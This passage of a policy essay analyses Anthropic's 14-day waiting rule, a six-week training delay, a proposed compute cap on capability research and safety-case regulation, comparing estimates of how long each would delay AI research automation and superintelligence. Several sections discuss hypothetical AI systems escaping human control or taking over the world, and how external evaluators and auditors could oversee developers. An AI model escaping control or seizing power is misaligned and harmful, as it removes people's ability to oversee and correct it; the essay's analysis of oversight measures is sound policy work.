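| Evidence | Nobody has to show that a model is dangerous. It is enough that the model "advances the frontier of capabilities". |
| Response | Anthropic does not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. |
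| Force | Anthropic "will not" do so, but it calls the rule an experiment. |
| Judge | The rule's wording names nobody. Embedded evaluators could report a breach. |
| Timing | The period starts when training ends. |
| Exit | The period ends after 14 days. |

The timing and the exit are clear. If training ends on 1 March, an employee who asks on 10 March whether the new model may help her design a better training method should get the same answer from everyone. Nobody has to estimate how much research has sped up, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires that estimate.

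But someone, presumably Anthropic, has to decide whether the model "advances the frontier". Suppose a new Claude model is better than all of Anthropic's earlier models but worse than one of OpenAI's. The rule applies if "the frontier" means Anthropic's own best model, but not if it means the best model anywhere. The first reading is more sensible, because the rule is meant to stop a company from using its own improvements too quickly. It is also easier to check, since Anthropic cannot test its rivals' unreleased models.

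Even on that reading, the rule could miss some important models. A model that only matches the company's best one but costs a tenth as much to run has not advanced the frontier of capabilities, yet researchers could run ten times as many copies of it. The wording also covers only the days "after training". Developers save versions of a model during training, and read literally, the rule would let staff use one of those to work on the next model. Anthropic may well not intend this, and could fix it by adding a sentence.

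The proposed law has a different weakness, because it would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A developer could train ten models, each 5% better than the last by some measure, and argue that no single step was significant. The tenth would be 63% better than the model the developer started from.

The limit on use also needs interpretation. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), safety and security staff may use the new model during the 14 days. This exemption is reasonable because they need time with a model to find its faults. But a researcher who uses it to study why training makes models deceptive might also discover a bug that made them worse at mathematics. Her research would then improve capabilities even though it was aimed at safety. A rule based on the aims of research would permit her work, but one based on its effects might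 not.

Evaluators from METR could help with such cases. Amodei's September essay gives embedded evaluators the job of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents, and Anthropic has begun working with them. They could tell the public that staff had used a new model on the fifth day. But if Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether a model advanced the frontier, the wording of the rule would not settle whose view counts.

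The six-week training delay has an exact minimum length, but its end depends on the company's own judgement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's condition for extending it: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic's other measure, a fixed wait, can by contrast end before anybody has learned anything. A fixed wait would protect people better if it ended after 14 days or when a named set of tests was complete, whichever came later.

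### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how long these measures would delay AI development. Lifland, who wrote up the results, uses two milestones: full automation of AI research, reached when an AI system matches the best human researchers, and automation of nearly all white-collar work. He projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of research by about 2 months and white-collar automation by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay research automation by about 2 weeks and white-collar automation by about 4 weeks.

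These figures are all medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes, generously by Lifland's own account, that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's wording of the law would require developers to wait only after significant improvements. The 14-day figures assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration, whereas Anthropic has promised an experiment.

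*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
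| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Although developers would wait again after each new model, the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model would let researchers work twice as fast. During a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 7 days with the new model, so the wait sets them back by 7 days. If the new model would make them only 10% faster, the wait sets them back by little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore cause the longest delays when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when the time is most needed.

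The six-week training delay does even less by this measure. Lifland's model gives a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has delayed a training run without stopping research. Its staff will probably have found better methods by January, so the later run should produce a better model than a November run would have.

Six weeks may still be a lot for Anthropic to give up in a close race, even if it delays a danger by only a few days. But Anthropic's main purpose was to improve alignment and security, not to cause delay. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If those repairs prevent theft of the model weights, the six weeks achieved more than a 3-day delay, but a model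 of research speed cannot measure that benefit.

### Häggström's 84 days

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a much simpler calculation. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI systems from taking control of the world. If Anthropic waits 14 days each time, it gains 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months.

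He assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that nobody makes any progress during the 14 days and that no backlog of improvements builds up for researchers to use once the wait is over. In the example above, where each new model doubles the speed of research, six waits gain only 42 days. He also suspects that six generations is too many. With twenty generations the total would be 280 days, so the result depends heavily on the number of generations, which nobody knows.

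Häggström had compared the September essay's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop. Three extra months of life would normally delight him, but he objects that Anthropic has better options, including giving up the project. He wants it to take any chance of delay without waiting for its rivals, which is part of the dispute over whether one company should pause on its own.

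His verdict doesn't depend much on the arithmetic, because he would presumably find 280 days inadequate too. But the number gave him something definite to criticise, whereas he could say only that the September essay seemed too weak, and had to guess at the speed Amodei had in mind.

### A limit on computing power

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any of these measures slows Anthropic down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the training delay asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. That may be true, but relying on insiders to speak up is a poor substitute for being able to check.

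In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose a way to check how much computing a company uses to make models more capable, and a limit to go with it. Each company would first record every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, chip type and duration. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

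In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for filters against misuse and 4% for other research, while about 7% stands idle. A cap would limit capability research to a fixed share of the total. At 15%, this company would have to cut capability research by more than three-quarters, but it could use the freed chips for customers or safety research. The cap would therefore be less wasteful than the size of the cut suggests, although customers may not want that much more AI at a price that covers the cost of the chips.

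Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, or runaway AI self-improvement, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

The one-year estimate for the 15% cap is several times longer than any of the estimates for waiting periods, but the comparison is not quite fair because the cap is a far heavier burden than a 60-day wait. A cap of 60% would hardly affect the company in the example, and a waiting period of 300 days might delay progress a great deal. The estimates show that this cap is stricter than these waiting periods, but not that caps work better than similarly burdensome waiting periods. Because Lifland, Larsen and Dean work for the same group, and Gould and Bostock used its model, an error in how that model treats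 research could distort several of the estimates together.

The cap also limits only the share of computing power that goes to capability research, so the amount can still grow. If the company's total computing power grew fourfold, 15% of the new total would be 60% of the old one, and capability research would have almost as many chips as before. A legislator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage over time or cap the amount.

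The main difficulty is defining capability research. Larsen and Dean say it is "hard to give a crisp definition of this" and that there are many edge cases. They would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably does both, so it would use up part of the 15%. This rule prevents a company from relabelling its capability research as safety work, but it makes some useful safety work compete with capability research for scarce chips.

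Serving customers raises a similar problem, because a company can train its next model on customers' conversations with the current one. The disclosures would therefore show separately how much of the work of serving customers feeds back into training.

Larsen and Dean think the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot greatly improve its models with the chips outside the cap. They are mostly right. If reviewers misclassify 1% of the jobs, the cap is slightly looser or tighter than intended, whereas one wrong decision about whether a model "advances the frontier" switches off the 14-day rule entirely. But someone still has to judge which effects are large, and companies would have a strong reason to find new methods just outside the definition. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

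Their disclosures would be useful even without a cap. Under a waiting period, an auditor with a complete record of jobs could see whether a new model had run on research tasks in its first 14 days. The same record would help answer the commenter's question about the training delay.

### Why not wait for a safety case?

Amodei's fifth principle would bar developers from training or deploying a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is an if-then commitment that the government would enforce. To show that its safeguards had improved enough, a developer would probably have to submit something like a safety case.

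Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, argues against using safety cases to pace AI development for now. In the version Westover describes, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

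One of his objections is that a company can do harm without releasing a dangerous model. Thieves might steal its research methods and use them to build one, even if the company never does. This is an argument against rules that cover only deployment. Amodei's principle also covers training, but stolen methods would still be a problem under it.

Westover also thinks that such a rule may take effect too late. A driver heading for a cliff could plan to brake just before the edge, but her brakes may work less well than she expects, even if she knows exactly where the edge is. A waiting period or a cap slows development from the start.

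His more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to let development continue. He thinks they would probably end up approving dangerous development. METR's difficulty in telling whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress gives his objection some support, since that is surely easier to judge than whether a very capable model is safe.

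Unlike a safety case, however, a cap does not measure danger, so the burden it imposes may not be proportionate. A developer that found a reliable method of alignment would have to go as slowly as one that had found nothing, and a developer well under 15% could still train a model that escapes. A cap gains time, whereas a safety case is supposed to determine when to stop or go on. Lifland accepts this, and although he sees "many huge problems" in letting a government block models, he supports giving it that power because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

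### Is a small first step worth taking?

Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14, which is the obvious complaint about Anthropic's rule. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies, which have to weigh safety against investors' demand for new models. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Competitors were also using self-improvement. Constantin notes that the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

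Amodei defends the 14-day wait as a start. He says that Anthropic may lengthen it over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He also believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it because employees and customers come to expect it.

Lifland wants much more than the 14-day period, but he calls it "non-negligible" and thinks it good practice for longer ones. Its value as practice seems the best argument for it. Nobody has yet run a frontier laboratory under a waiting period, and 14 days is long enough to find out whether staff can separate safety research from capability research, or what they do about half-trained models. Congress would write a better law if Anthropic published the answers. The rule would reveal much less if Anthropic already spent two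 weeks testing each new model before researchers could use it, because the rule would then change hardly anything.

"May increase" is also a weak promise. Anthropic could instead commit to 14 days for the next model, 30 for the one after and 60 for the third, and state what would make it depart from the schedule. That would still be a small first step, but critics could tell whether the next increase was due.

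The dispute over days stems from a disagreement about how dangerous the next few models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's position requires him to believe that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. On that view, two extra weeks of testing per model are worth having, and more can be added as needed. Mowshowitz considers even the best practice in Anthropic's race "woefully inadequate". Häggström thinks the company may well kill everyone, so two weeks per model seem absurd to him. Yet he and Amodei would agree about what the rule lets Anthropic do with a new model on the tenth day, so making the rule more exact would not bring their views any closer.

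Amodei's own standard is a better test of the number than Häggström's, because Amodei chose it. He hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. They find that lengthening the waiting period from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 days for each extra day of waiting. If that rate held for longer periods, developers would have to wait about six months after each new model to delay superintelligence by one year. They would probably have to wait longer, since the first 14 days add more delay per day than the next 46. The agency in Amodei's proposed law could lengthen the waiting period that far, but Anthropic would have to make its own waiting period thirteen times as long.
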